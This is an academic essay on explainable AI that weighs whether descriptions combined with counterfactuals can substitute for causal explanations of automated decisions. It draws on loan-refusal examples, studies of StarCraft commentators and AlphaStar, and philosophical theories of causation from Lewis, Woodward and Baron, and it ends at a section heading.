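# Description plus counterfactuals as a substitute for causal explanations of automated decisions

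## The kinds of explanation and the claim to be tested

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to help people understand automated decisions. It grew as banks, hospitals and courts adopted machine-learning models, many of them so complex that nobody can say why a given input led to a given output. Most methods in the field are meant to supply that reason. Another approach takes less work because the explainer doesn't give the reason, and instead describes what the system did and adds what could happen next, or what would have happened if the facts had been different. Researchers disagree about how far such an account can replace a causal one.

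Suppose a person who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan, and the bank's automated system rejects the application. The bank could explain the decision in four ways.

| What the bank tells the applicant | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|
| "The system scored your application and refused it." | What-explanation: what the system did, or the state it is in |
| "If you apply again this month, the system will refuse again." | What-could-happen statement: what will or may happen next, or what someone could have done |
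| "If your income had been £45,000, you would have got the loan." | Counterfactual explanation: the decision would have been different had certain inputs been different |
| "The system sets a limit on repayments as a share of income. On £30,000 you were over it, and nothing else in your file made up for that." | Why-explanation: what caused the decision, and how those causes led to it |

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used these income figures when it proposed the counterfactual explanation as a new type. A what-plus-counterfactual account combines a what-explanation with a what-could-happen statement, a counterfactual explanation, or both. An applicant who receives one learns the outcome and perhaps how to change it, but is not told about the limit on repayments.

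### The questions people ask of a system

The computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey sorted explanations of context-aware software, which acts on sensor data about its user's situation, by the question the user asks. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) later restated the list of questions for machine learning in general in *Why these Explanations?*. A "what" question asks for the system's current output. A "why" question asks how the system got from its current inputs to that output, and the answer usually gives the rules that fired or the weight of each input. A "why not" question asks why the system did not produce another output that the user expected. The list also includes simpler questions, such as which input values the system is using and how certain it is of its output.

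Two further types are "what if" and "how to". A what-if explanation gives the output for a chosen input, such as what the bank's system would do at an income of £40,000. A how-to explanation gives an input that would produce a chosen output, such as the income that would secure the loan. The £45,000 statement answers the how-to question. It also partly answers "why not", since it names a difference between this applicant and one whom the system would have accepted. Lim and colleagues regard why-not answers of this sort as effectively how-to answers.

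Whether it answers "why" is less clear. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) extended the list to nine types for product designers and matched each with available software. It split "how to" into "how to be that" (get a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (keep the current one). The guide lists methods that generate counterfactuals under "why not" and "how to be that". Under "why", it lists methods that rank the inputs, state a rule that guarantees the output, or show similar cases. The guide is based on survey papers and comments from five data scientists and researchers, so it is better evidence of how practitioners classify explanations than of what users learn from them.

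*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller holds that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He ranks questions by the reasoning they require. What-questions require only associating events. How-questions, including what-if questions, require simulating a change in the situation. Why-questions require mentally undoing past events and working out what would have followed. On this ranking, a counterfactual about the past requires the same kind of reasoning as a why-explanation, but a forecast does not. A description with counterfactuals about the past is therefore a more promising substitute for a why-explanation than a description with forecasts.

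### A definition and a formula

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. Their template contains the word "because", so even the original version includes a causal claim as well as the counterfactual.

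Later work usually writes the idea as a search for the smallest input change that flips the output. In a form slightly simplified from White and d’Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, it reads:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{cost}(\delta;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{class}(m(x+\delta))\neq \mathrm{class}(m(x))$$

Here *x* is the list of inputs for one person, *m* is the model, and *m*(*x*) is its prediction for that person. The function "class" turns the prediction into a label such as "refuse" or "grant". The symbol δ stands for a change to the inputs, with a zero for every input left alone, and cost(δ; *x*) measures the size of that change. The expression "arg min" selects the smallest change that alters the label, and δ* is the result. For the loan applicant, δ* adds £15,000 to income and changes nothing else. Many methods also require that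 the change be feasible, which rules out lowering someone's age, and that the altered inputs resemble those of people in the data.

A counterfactual explanation depends partly on the model and partly on the cost function, which reflects a decision by whoever set up the search about which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race, then searched for the changes that would give each student an exactly average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39. When the cost was the sum of squared changes, the search returned a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. When the cost was the sum of absolute changes, each divided by the variable's typical spread, the search on the same network returned an unchanged grade average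 and a test score of 34. For another student, the squared version returned an impossible grade average of −1.6. Wachter and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on the cost function, and suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often serve a person better than the single closest one.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and counterfactuals

The idea that description plus possibilities might replace a why-explanation comes from *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), a study of esports commentators. Its category "what could happen" covers both what a player will do and what a player could have done, although these statements differ in meaning and in the evidence they need.

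A forecast says what is going to happen, as when a commentator predicts that a player will chase off the enemy's transports. A conditional forecast depends on a condition that may or may not be met, as in "if he gets a warning, he will be able to retreat behind his wall". Psychologists call a conditional forecast about an action a "prefactual", which Epstude, Scholl and Roese (2016), in *Prefactual thoughts*, define as an if-then proposition linking an action to an outcome that may follow in the future. A counterfactual concerns a condition that was not met, as in "if he had had a warning, he would have retreated".

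Forecasts, with or without conditions, can rest on correlation alone. Barometers do not cause rain, but a falling needle supports the forecast that it will rain, and also the conditional forecast "if the needle falls tonight, it will rain tomorrow". It does not support the counterfactual claim that rain would have followed if someone had forced the needle down. A commentator can therefore predict well without telling the audience anything about causes.

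These claims also differ in how we can check them. We can check a forecast by waiting, and a conditional forecast too if its condition comes about. But nobody can rerun a match between two people to see what a warning would have done. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), a comparison of counterfactuals in causal inference and in explainable AI, describes this as a missing-data problem, because we can't observe what would have happened to a treated person without the treatment. Counterfactuals about a fixed model are much easier to check. The bank can enter £45,000 in place of £30,000, run the system again and see the result.

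That ease does not carry over to advice. "If your income reaches £45,000, you will get the loan" is a conditional forecast. It can turn out to be wrong even though the matching counterfactual is true, because the bank may have replaced the model by then or the applicant's other circumstances may have changed.

### Two objects of a why-question

An applicant who asks "why?" may want to know why the model turned these inputs into a refusal. They may also want to know why the inputs have the values they do, such as why their income is £30,000 and how it depends on occupation, age or neighbourhood. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, distinguishes these questions. The model and its inputs cause the output, whereas the way income and postcode affect each other is a fact about society.

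Counterfactual explanations concern the model. Wachter and colleagues state that their approach needs no knowledge of the causal structure of the world, and they base this on the theory of knowledge. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to say that *q* explains a person's belief in *p* if the person would not believe *p* were *q* false, whatever the real relation between *q* and *p*. For example, someone might trust a neighbour because the neighbour is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust even though it has no bearing on whether the neighbour deserves it. White and d’Avila Garcez object that nobody has argued for this step from a condition on knowledge to a form of explanation. The objection is fair, but the Capricorn case suits its purpose well enough, because a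 person auditing a bad model wants to find this sort of groundless dependence.

The two questions are easy to confuse in practice. Liao and colleagues worked with a team building a model to predict patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. One of the nine doctors and research nurses interviewed asked whether the patient's care could be adjusted, and the researchers classified this as "how to be that", a question about getting a different prediction. But the clinician wanted a healthier patient. Deleting an old diagnosis from the record might lower the predicted risk without improving the patient's health.

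### Three strengths of the claim

Dodge and colleagues suggest that commentators found a potentially "satisficing" approximation of "why" by combining "what" with "what could happen". The word comes from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who used it in the 1950s to describe how people choose with limited time and information. They set a level of acceptability and take the first option that reaches it, rather than comparing every option to find the best. A satisficing explanation is therefore good enough for the time and effort available. Anyone who calls an explanation satisficing should say what level it has to reach, and people can set that level for very different purposes.

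In its weakest form, the claim is only that describing what happened and adding counterfactuals is good enough under time pressure. Commentators speak while the match goes on, and a why-explanation takes both speaker and audience time because it has to connect a past event to a present or future one. A why-explanation could still be better for anyone able to stop and listen.

A stronger version of the claim is that the account is as useful to people as a why-explanation, whether or not they are under time pressure. Wachter and colleagues come close to this when they argue that a description of a model's internal workings may have little practical value for the person affected, while counterfactuals are easy to follow and help people understand a decision, challenge it and change the next one. Testing the claim would require comparing people who received each kind of explanation.

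The strongest version of the claim is that the account carries the same information as a why-explanation. This is false for a single counterfactual, as an example from White and d'Avila Garcez shows. A bank refuses a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. His salary may have had no effect on the model's output until it reached exactly $35,000, or the model may have produced an approval at $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is consistent with both, so Mr Jones cannot work out from it which causal rule the model follows, meaning how its output changes with its inputs. More counterfactuals would narrow the possibilities, and a user with unlimited what-if queries could in principle map the whole rule. Baron takes a middle position, that counterfactual explanations give real causal information about the model but do not reliably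 give all of it.

One of these versions can be true without another being true. For example, the same information may help people less if it is worded badly, and someone who needs only one fact may be no worse off without the rest.

### Standards of adequacy

Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explaining a decision to the people it affects: to help them understand it, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a different result. Understanding needs to be divided further, because feeling that one understands, holding true beliefs about causes, and predicting the system's next decision can each occur without the others.

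Felt understanding is the least demanding standard and the easiest to apply, because researchers can measure it with a questionnaire. Baron points out that people may find an explanation compelling because it is familiar or because it offers a clear plan of action. Counterfactual explanations often offer such a plan, so high ratings for them are weak evidence that people have grasped the cause.

Requiring true belief about causes is a stricter standard. On Baron's account, a person understands why something happened only if they correctly believe that a particular factor caused it. They have partial causal understanding if they identify at least one cause of the model's output, and full understanding if they identify all the causes and no false ones. "The system will refuse you again" doesn't identify a cause, so it fails this standard even when it is accurate. The £45,000 statement can give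 partial understanding if income was a cause.

An experimenter tests prediction by showing people new applications and asking what the system would decide. Success means that the explanation carried over to other cases, though people can also succeed by picking up correlations. Lim and colleagues pair what-if and how-to explanations with the goal of predicting and controlling a system, and inputs, why and why-not explanations with the goal of finding causes. If they are right, a what-plus-counterfactual account should do better on the prediction standard than on the true-belief standard. However, they derive this pairing from theories of reasoning and present it as a position to build on.

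Recourse means steps a person can take to get a different decision in future, and here the causal structure of the world matters again. A new job might raise an applicant's salary but reset their length of employment, which the bank also considers. White and d'Avila Garcez stress that changing one input often changes others, so advice computed as if each input changed independently may not work.

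Grounds to contest are facts a person could use to challenge the decision, such as an error in the data or an improper factor. An applicant who earns £50,000 learns from the £45,000 statement that the bank's record must be wrong. Improper factors are harder to establish. Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactuals for the sample of law students. Those for the two Black students required a higher test score and a change of race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but those for the white students changed only the test score. Both sets came from the same network, so a white student who concluded from the explanation that race played no part would have been mistaken.

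## How game commentators explain play without saying why

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight for territory, all in real time rather than in turns. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so both send scouts to learn what the other is building. Professional matches have live commentators, usually in pairs, whom fans call shoutcasters. Dodge and colleagues studied them to find out how an automated explainer might help someone, such as the owner of a self-driving car in heavy traffic, keep up with a fast-moving AI. The commentators' job is similar because they work out what a player is doing, judge it, and explain it at once to an audience that can't ask questions.

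### Ten games and 1,024 explanations

The researchers picked ten matches from the top-level tournaments of 2016 and 2017 and randomly chose one game from each. Sixteen commentators appeared in the ten videos, some more than once. Because commentators also fill quiet moments with jokes, the researchers first removed statements that did not help explain the game. Two researchers independently judged the same 32% of the statements, reached 95% agreement, and divided up the rest. This filtering left 1,024 explanations.

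The researchers then labelled each explanation with the question it implicitly answered. They used Lim and Dey's question types and added one for judgments about the quality of play. Two of them labelled the same 34% of the explanations and reached 80% agreement before splitting the rest. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both people applied by the number at least one applied.

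| Question answered | Number | Example, in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| What | 595 | A group of aircraft is moving forward too |
| What could happen | 376 | A player is about to chase off the enemy's transports |
| How to | 233 | He should counter-attack right away |
| How good or bad was that action | 112 | Neeb picked off that target very well |
| Why | 27 | That allowed Dark to keep his fourth base and bring out stronger units |
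| Why didn't | 6 | The enemy worker left a while ago, so we knew that one kind of early attack wasn't coming |

The labels add up to 1,349 because one explanation could answer several questions. All ten pairs of commentators gave each type of answer in similar proportions, so the pattern does not come from one or two talkative pairs.

Commentators said why a player did something in only 27 of the 1,024 explanations, or about 3%. This surprised Dodge and colleagues, because why-explanations were the type people requested most in Lim and Dey's *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), a study of what people want to know about context-aware software. About 48 of its 250 participants (19%) asked for them.

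Lim and Dey's percentage is the share of people who wanted a reason, whereas Dodge and colleagues' is the share of utterances that supplied one. Twenty-seven why-explanations in ten games is nearly three a game, so a viewer who watched a whole game may well have heard one.

The 3% is also less certain than the agreement rate suggests. If why-explanations were spread evenly through the material, the portion that two researchers labelled contained about nine of them, among some 460 labels. The two could have disagreed about all nine and still reached 80% overall. *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) revisited the data and acknowledged that live commentators talk over one another, and that the researchers may have cut some why-explanations in half when they divided the speech into units. If someone splits "he is building air defences because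 he saw an aircraft" at the word "because", each half can pass for a description.

### The cost of a why-explanation

Dodge and colleagues argue that commentators avoid why-explanations because producing one requires connecting what a player learned earlier with what the player will do next. In one game, for example, a commentator said that a player called Snute, whose scouts had seen one enemy aircraft and then a second, was going to invest in air defences. Explaining why a player did not do something requires a similar connection, and Lim and Dey had found in other work that such explanations take even more mental effort to understand.

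Talking about past events takes time for both the commentator and the audience. The game goes on meanwhile, and the audience has to follow the digression without losing track of current play. The commentators in the study interrupted themselves and each other to keep up, but they still missed things. One pair had the camera on a fight at one base while a second fight destroyed another base, and they had to work out afterwards what had happened.

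A what-explanation avoids this problem because it describes the present, which the audience needs anyway to follow the game. A what-could-happen statement requires a prediction, but the commentator can make it from what is on the screen, without going back to earlier events. A listener who hears both may be able to connect the present event to the possible later one unaided. Dodge and colleagues therefore call the combination a potentially satisficing approximation of "why".

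The 2021 article illustrates this with a commentator who says that enemy soldiers are moving on to kill a player's workers, and adds that the player needs some units there. Penney and colleagues note that he never links the two events, although a knowledgeable listener might infer that the units would protect the workers. That inference requires knowledge of the game. A beginner who doesn't know that an army depends on the resources workers collect would learn about an attack and a possible reinforcement, but might not see how they are related.

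The argument about effort also fits only part of the what-could-happen category. The category includes forecasts, which can start from the present, but also statements about what a player could have done. On Miller's ranking, these counterfactuals take the same reasoning as a why-explanation, so they would save a commentator little effort. Dodge and colleagues do not say how many of the 376 statements were forecasts and how many were counterfactuals. The examples they print, about chasing off transports and retreating behind a wall after a warning, are both forecasts. If most of the 376 were like these, the study is mainly evidence about description plus forecasts and gives little support to description plus counterfactuals.

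Even the commentators' conditional statements differ from the counterfactual explanations a bank might offer. A commentator who says that a warning would let a player retreat is describing how the warning would affect the battle. The bank's statement about a £45,000 income instead names an input that would have changed the system's decision. A comparable comment would be that the player would have stayed at home if his scout had seen the enemy army.

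Dodge and colleagues expect why-explanations to be demanding for software as well. A program would have to work out which earlier action and which part of the system contributed to an outcome. These are the temporal and structural credit assignment problems, and both are hard. But a program can keep a complete record of the game, so unlike a commentator it would have no trouble recalling what a scout saw five minutes ago. Many automated decisions also leave time for an explanation afterwards, so a bank writing a letter about a decision has a weaker excuse than a commentator for leaving out the why-explanation.

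### Reasons that listeners can infer

Commentators probably told their audiences more about reasons than the low count of why-explanations suggests. Some of the 233 how-to statements gave a rule of play that also accounted for what a player was doing. One commentator remarked that a certain pair of units is generally very good, which suggests why the player had built an army of them. Another said that when four enemy units are on the other side of the map, a player has to produce more cheap fighters and therefore fewer workers. This implicitly explains why the player, Iasonu, was not making more workers. Dodge and colleagues note that the commentator could say this with little effort, because he only had to relate the current situation to a rule.

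Judgements about the quality of play can contain reasons too. A commentator praised a manoeuvre by the player Jjakji and added that Jjakji knew he could not fight his opponent head-on and needed to go around the edges. The commentator was saying what Jjakji believed and why he took the longer route, and it is hard to see what a why-explanation would have added. Dodge and colleagues use the remark as an example of a quality judgement that contains "why" information. They say that how-to statements and quality judgements "sometimes" contain it but give no count, so the share of explanations that conveyed a reason could be well above 3%.

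Commentators also hinted at strategy through the details they chose to mention. When one called a player's third base "really quick", experienced viewers could infer that the player was putting the economy first, since the player could have used the same resources to build soldiers. Another pointed out that a possible new base was close to the opponent, which would make it easier for the opponent to attack.

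The commentators based such remarks on a good deal of investigation. Commentators normally see the whole map, but the ones in the study switched 36 times to a view of only what one player could see, and 29 of those times they were assessing what the player had learned from scouting. What a player knows is good evidence of why he acts as he does. A program's plain log of actions would leave all of this out, so even if the commentators' what-explanations worked well, the log might not work as well.

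A rule of play explains a move by giving the reason a sensible player would have had, but the actual player may have had a different one. This risk is small among professionals who share training and conventions, and it grows when the player is unlike the people who made the rules.

### Did the combination do the explaining?

Dodge and colleagues describe commentators as pairing what happened with what could happen. These were the two most common types, but that does not show that they often occurred together. The article gives the number of utterances of each type but not the number that combined both. If every utterance received at least one label, 1,349 labels on 1,024 utterances leave 325 extra labels, so at most 325 utterances, or 32%, combined the two types. The minimum is zero, because the counts for the two types, 595 and 376, add up to only 971, so there may have been no overlap.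 The exact figure may be in the spreadsheet of question labels in the study's *Supplemental materials*.

A low figure would not refute the argument, since one commentator may describe an attack and the other predict the result in the next sentence, and viewers hear the commentary as a whole. But viewers could also piece together a why-explanation from separate sentences, and the researchers' method would have missed that too.

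A more serious gap is that no viewers took part. The study established what skilled explainers do under time pressure, but it did not measure whether the audience understood the players' decisions, or would have understood them better with more reasons. *Wait But Why* (2021) later took up the commentator analogy in an experiment with the game Dota 2.

Dodge and colleagues themselves offer a second explanation for the shortage of reasons. The commentators were professionals who presumably knew what their audience wanted, and the recordings were on websites that casual fans may never have visited. Expert viewers would have had little reason to ask why players did what they expected. On this account, the audience already had a why-explanation, so description plus counterfactuals did not replace one.

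Commentators may also leave out a player's reasons partly because they don't know them. They can see what he has scouted, but they can't ask him during the game what he was thinking. The developer of an automated system can inspect the model, rerun it and change its inputs, and so has less excuse for stopping at a description.

### What players wanted to know

A companion study by the same research group, *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017), looked at the demand for explanations. The researchers recruited 20 undergraduates with at least ten hours' experience of StarCraft, none of them computer science students. Working in pairs, the participants watched a 16-minute recording and tried to make sense of one player's decisions. They were told this player was an AI with some flaws, and they generally believed it. The player was actually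 a human professional, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough. Participants could pause and rewind, and they wrote down the decisions they thought were critical to the result.

The participants asked each other 202 questions aloud. The researchers labelled these with the categories from the commentator study, so the players' questions can be compared with what the commentators supplied.

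| Question | Share of players' 202 questions | Share of commentators' 1,349 labels |
|---|---|---|
| What | 73% | 44% |
| What could happen | 8% | 28% |
| How to | 4% | 17% |
| How good or bad was that action | 4% | 8% |
| Why | 7% | 2% |
| Why didn't | 3% | under 1% |

Penney and colleagues stress how well players' questions matched commentators' answers, since "what" was the most common type in both and reasons were rare in both. The two do agree on "what", and many of these questions were basic ones about which unit was on the screen or how many there were. But why and why-didn't questions together made up 10% of what players asked and only about 2% of what commentators answered. What-could-happen statements, the other half of the proposed substitute, were more common in the answers, at 28%, than in the questions, at 8%. Players may have seldom asked their partner about the future because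 the partner knew no more than they did, but that would also have discouraged them from asking why.

Two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, including 16 of the 21 why and why-didn't questions, while two other pairs asked one question each. The two pairs that asked the most also took the longest, at 55 and 61 minutes, which allows a rough check on the argument from time pressure. If people neglected reasons only because they were in a hurry, these two pairs should have devoted a larger share of their questions to reasons. One did, at 15%, but the other's share was 6%, compared with 8% for the remaining eight pairs combined. The slower pairs asked more questions of every kind, with no clear shift towards "why".

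Surprise seems to have mattered more. About half of the why and why-didn't questions came after a participant saw something unexpected, or failed to see something expected. One participant saw a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent them to fight. Two pairs who remarked that the play was standard asked no such questions. Lim and Dey had also found that people want reasons more when a system behaves unexpectedly.

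Participants' wording may also have hidden some of their demand for reasons. The researchers labelled nine expressions of surprise as "what" questions, including "What the hell was that?", which someone could ask to learn the reason for a move. Other participants phrased their puzzlement as a statement, such as one who found it interesting that the AI still hadn't taken certain resources. The researchers counted only questions, so they left that remark out, although Penney and colleagues recognised in their later article that it raises the question of why the player had left the resources alone.

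The recording also let the researchers see what the players overlooked. Once fighting began, most players stopped noting scouting as critical, even though it continued and the commentators who had covered the same game kept talking about it. Eight of the ten pairs thought building new bases was important, yet they missed several, nearly always because they were watching units in or near combat. A what-explanation could have helped them at those moments by pointing out an event that affected the outcome, since they had to notice a new base before they could ask why it was built.

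### Commentary on a real AI

In 2019, after these two studies, DeepMind released videos of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that had beaten the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. The third study in the 2021 article examines two of the original commentators' live coverage of these matches. It also uses recorded analyses by one of them, Artosis, and by MaNa, who could both pause and rewind. Penney and colleagues found that even these experts struggled to understand and judge some of AlphaStar's unconventional play.

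Part of the trouble was that commentators normally rely on conventions, which AlphaStar didn't always follow. Most professionals would build a wall of structures at the entrance to their base in this kind of match, and the commentators considered it the best way to play. AlphaStar usually didn't build one. When it did in its third game against MaNa, he complained that he could see no "tendencies" in its play. Penney and colleagues suggest this may be because DeepMind had used five different network configurations under one name. MaNa may have been looking for one player's habits when he was facing several players, and he could not have learned this even from a perfect description of each game.

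AlphaStar's worker count also puzzled the commentators. Players generally think 16 workers are enough to collect minerals at one base, and the game's display turns red above that number. AlphaStar often had more than 20. The commentators first treated this as a mistake, and one said that going beyond 24 was pointless. They became less sure as AlphaStar kept winning, and during a later exhibition match Artosis wondered whether "maybe all of us have been undermaking probes" (workers).

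Artosis then studied the recordings, found that AlphaStar had the higher income, and proposed two reasons for its surplus of workers. Extra workers would make enemy raids less damaging, and they could move to a new base as soon as it was ready. These are sensible reasons for a player to build more workers, but they may not be what produced the behaviour in AlphaStar. Penney and colleagues distinguish "Why would anyone do that?" from "Why did you, specifically you, do that?" Artosis's knowledge of the game let him answer the first question but not the second.

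A counterfactual can show that a move helped without explaining why the system made it. In MaNa's fifth game, AlphaStar put a pylon, a cheap support structure, inside MaNa's own base. Artosis thought at first that it was about as worthless as anything could be. After roughly eight minutes of analysis he changed his mind, reasoning that without the pylon MaNa's units would have been free to look around and might have found the structure AlphaStar was building nearby. If he was right, the pylon helped AlphaStar. To explain why AlphaStar built it, he would also have needed to know which features of the situation led the network to build a pylon, and what it would have done had they been different.

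MaNa, who lost the game, had suspected a "master plan" while playing and later said that AlphaStar's actions had made no sense to him. Artosis was wary of his own explanations, warning that "you don't want to just rationalize everything". Although he had the full recording and as much time as he wanted, he admitted that he could not find a real explanation for why units repeatedly walked forward, turned round and walked back.

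## What a counterfactual statement tells us about causes

Artosis could work out what AlphaStar's pylon had achieved, but not what led the program to build it. But two influential philosophical theories define causes by what would have been different without them. If they are right, anyone who states a true counterfactual about a decision is already talking about its causes, and explaining why the decision was made may add little.

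### Lewis on causes as difference-makers

The American philosopher David Lewis published the best-known theory of this kind in 1973. He thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference", without which some or all of its effects would have been absent. On his definition, one event causally depends on another, separate event if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis assessed counterfactual claims by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world with both A and C is more like ours than any world with A but without C.

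Lewis held that causal dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, since a backup cause might have produced the same effect. On this view, the bank's statement about a £45,000 income identifies a cause of the refusal, because the bank would not have refused the application if the application had recorded the higher income.

Lewis also argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. That history is always too long and complicated to report in full, and a person who identifies one part of it has still explained something. This is the best philosophical case for letting a counterfactual stand in for a why-explanation, because even if the counterfactual leaves out most of the causal history, so does every other explanation.

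Lewis's theory gives less support to the way software chooses which counterfactual to report. In his theory, closeness between worlds determines whether a counterfactual is true. The bank can check this for its own system by rerunning the model, without judging closeness. The software uses closeness to pick one true counterfactual out of many. Even if Lewis is right that the reported input was a cause, the input needing the smallest change may not have been the most important one.

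### Counterfactuals that are not about causes

Some true counterfactuals have nothing to do with causes. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" does not cause you to write "Larry", because it is part of doing so. Baron gives the example of a diamond, which would not have been hard if its molecules had not formed a tight lattice. The lattice makes up the hardness rather than causing it. He also gives a mathematical example. If 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than one and itself, but this is not a causal relation, because numbers do not cause anything.

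Lewis excluded the "Larry" case by requiring the two events to be distinct, so that neither is part of the other or implies it. Explanations of decisions can break this requirement without anyone noticing. A StarCraft player loses when their last building is destroyed, so a commentator who says the player would still be in the game with one building left is stating the rules, not a cause of the defeat. Similarly, a bank might tell an applicant, "If you had not been in our high-risk band, we would have approved you." If "high-risk band" is only the bank's name for the scores it refuses, the applicant learns only that the bank refused.

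The barometer raises a different problem, because falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain. Someone might reason that if the needle had not fallen, the pressure could not have fallen either, and so it would not have rained. This makes the rain seem to depend on the needle. Lewis called the step from the needle back to the pressure "backtracking" and ruled it out. He said that when we imagine a change, we should normally keep the past as it was until about the moment of the change. The pressure would then still have fallen, and it would still have rained.

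Baron reports that philosophers generally consider Lewis's restrictions insufficient, because they have found counterfactuals that satisfy all of them and still do not indicate a cause. He therefore tests counterfactual explanations against a later theory.

### Woodward's interventions and rules

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, set out that theory in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), building on an approach he shares with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Woodward asks what would happen if someone intervened. An intervention on a variable overrides whatever normally sets it. It may affect the outcome only through that variable, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. Forcing the barometer's needle down is such an intervention, and it does not cause rain.

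Woodward defines *X* as a direct cause of *Y*, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while every other variable in the set stays fixed. This definition suits automated decisions well because rerunning a model with one input changed is such an intervention, and a cleaner one than most sciences can make.

But Woodward requires an explanation to do more than identify a cause. According to White and d'Avila Garcez, his definition says that an explanation of why *Y* has a certain value needs a generalisation *G*, which relates changes in *X* to changes in *Y*, and a statement of *X*'s actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. *G* must give the actual value of *Y* for the actual value of *X*, and must correctly give a different value of *Y* for at least one intervention on *X*. The recipient can then use *G* to answer questions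 about what would have happened in other circumstances.

A generalisation can fail this test too. White and d'Avila Garcez recall a standard counterexample to an older theory that explaining an event means deducing it from a general law. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he avoids pregnancy. The deduction is sound but explains nothing, because he would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

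Woodward's theory therefore only partly supports the defence of counterfactual explanations. It makes counterfactuals essential to explanation, but it also requires a rule that generates them. "You earn £30,000 and were refused; on £45,000 you would have been accepted" gives the applicant's actual income and one result the rule would produce, but the applicant still has to guess the rule.

### Baron's two tests

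Baron uses Woodward's definition of a cause but not his account of explanation. He asks whether a method of explanation always gives true information about causes (basic causal certification) and whether it always gives all of that information (complete causal certification). He concludes that counterfactual explanations pass the basic test but not the complete one.

Baron's main example is Sara, a single 25-year-old loan applicant who lives in Fitzroy, a suburb of Melbourne. She has an income of 60,000, savings of 20,000 and debts of 200,000. The bank refuses her and lists the smallest changes that would have led its model to accept her. Baron gives two versions of the list.

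| One input changes at a time | Two inputs change together |
|---|---|
| Income 4,000 higher | Income 4,000 higher, and married |
| Savings 4,000 higher | Savings 4,000 higher, and debt 20,000 lower |
| Age six years lower | Age six years lower, and living in Carlton |

Each single change in the list alters the decision while everything else stays fixed, so income, savings and age all meet Woodward's definition of a direct cause. The list is less informative about how they matter. Baron's summary is that Sara was too young, but the listed change makes her 19, which suggests that she was too old. The model might also have accepted her at 32, because a search for the smallest change would have stopped at 19 without reporting it. Sara therefore knows that her age counted but cannot tell whether waiting would help.

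The paired changes need another step, because neither marriage nor 4,000 more in income would have changed the decision alone. Woodward's definition is relative to a set of variables, and Baron points out that we can choose a set in which income and marital status together form one variable. Changing that combined variable while holding the others fixed alters the decision. The pair is therefore a cause, and Baron calls each member "part of a cause". The same reasoning applies to any number of changed inputs, so every counterfactual explanation passes the basic test.

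This makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose a model ignores race, and a careless search returns a counterfactual that changes both an applicant's race and income. Changing both alters the decision because the income change does, so race counts as part of a cause under Baron's definition. A search that found the smallest change would not return this counterfactual, since changing income alone is a smaller change. But many practical searches stop at a small change that works, without any guarantee that it is the smallest.

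The remedy is to require that no smaller group of changes would have had the same effect. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, includes such a requirement in his definition of counterfactual dependence. He also proves that counterfactual explanations, as he defines them, always contain at least one factor that actually caused the outcome. With this requirement, Baron's positive result that a well-made counterfactual explanation conveys something true about causes seems secure.

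The complete test fails because the search reports only the closest changes. If a small change to one input and a larger change to another would each alter the decision, both inputs are causes, but the applicant may be told only about the smaller change. Sara's debt might be an unreported cause of this kind if lowering it would get her accepted only once she owed nothing. Methods that report only feasible changes also exclude a change of race, and Baron notes that this almost guarantees that the explanation will omit race when race is a cause.

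Baron's other applicant, Alex, suspects that the bank refused him because of his race. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that defines distance so that any change of race counts as larger than any change of income, savings or debt. The bank can then hide the role of race without altering the model, because every counterfactual it gives Alex is true and none mentions race. Race may also matter only in combination with income, so a check on race alone could miss its effect.

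Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would contain every cause, including every combination of inputs that jointly formed a cause, and end with an assurance that there were no others. The second would contain counterfactuals the person could act on. He suggests putting the causes in a searchable database so that nobody has to read them all. He admits that someone would need to show that the computation is feasible. Alex's seven inputs form 127 possible groups, and each group can take many combinations of values. With 30 inputs there would be more than a billion groups.

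Even the complete list would not be an explanation in Woodward's sense. An entry such as "income was a cause on its own" leaves out how high an income has to be. Because any possible value counts, however extreme, the list also would not distinguish an input that matters only at zero debt from one that matters at every step. Sara would need the rule to learn either of these things.

### Two rules behind one counterfactual

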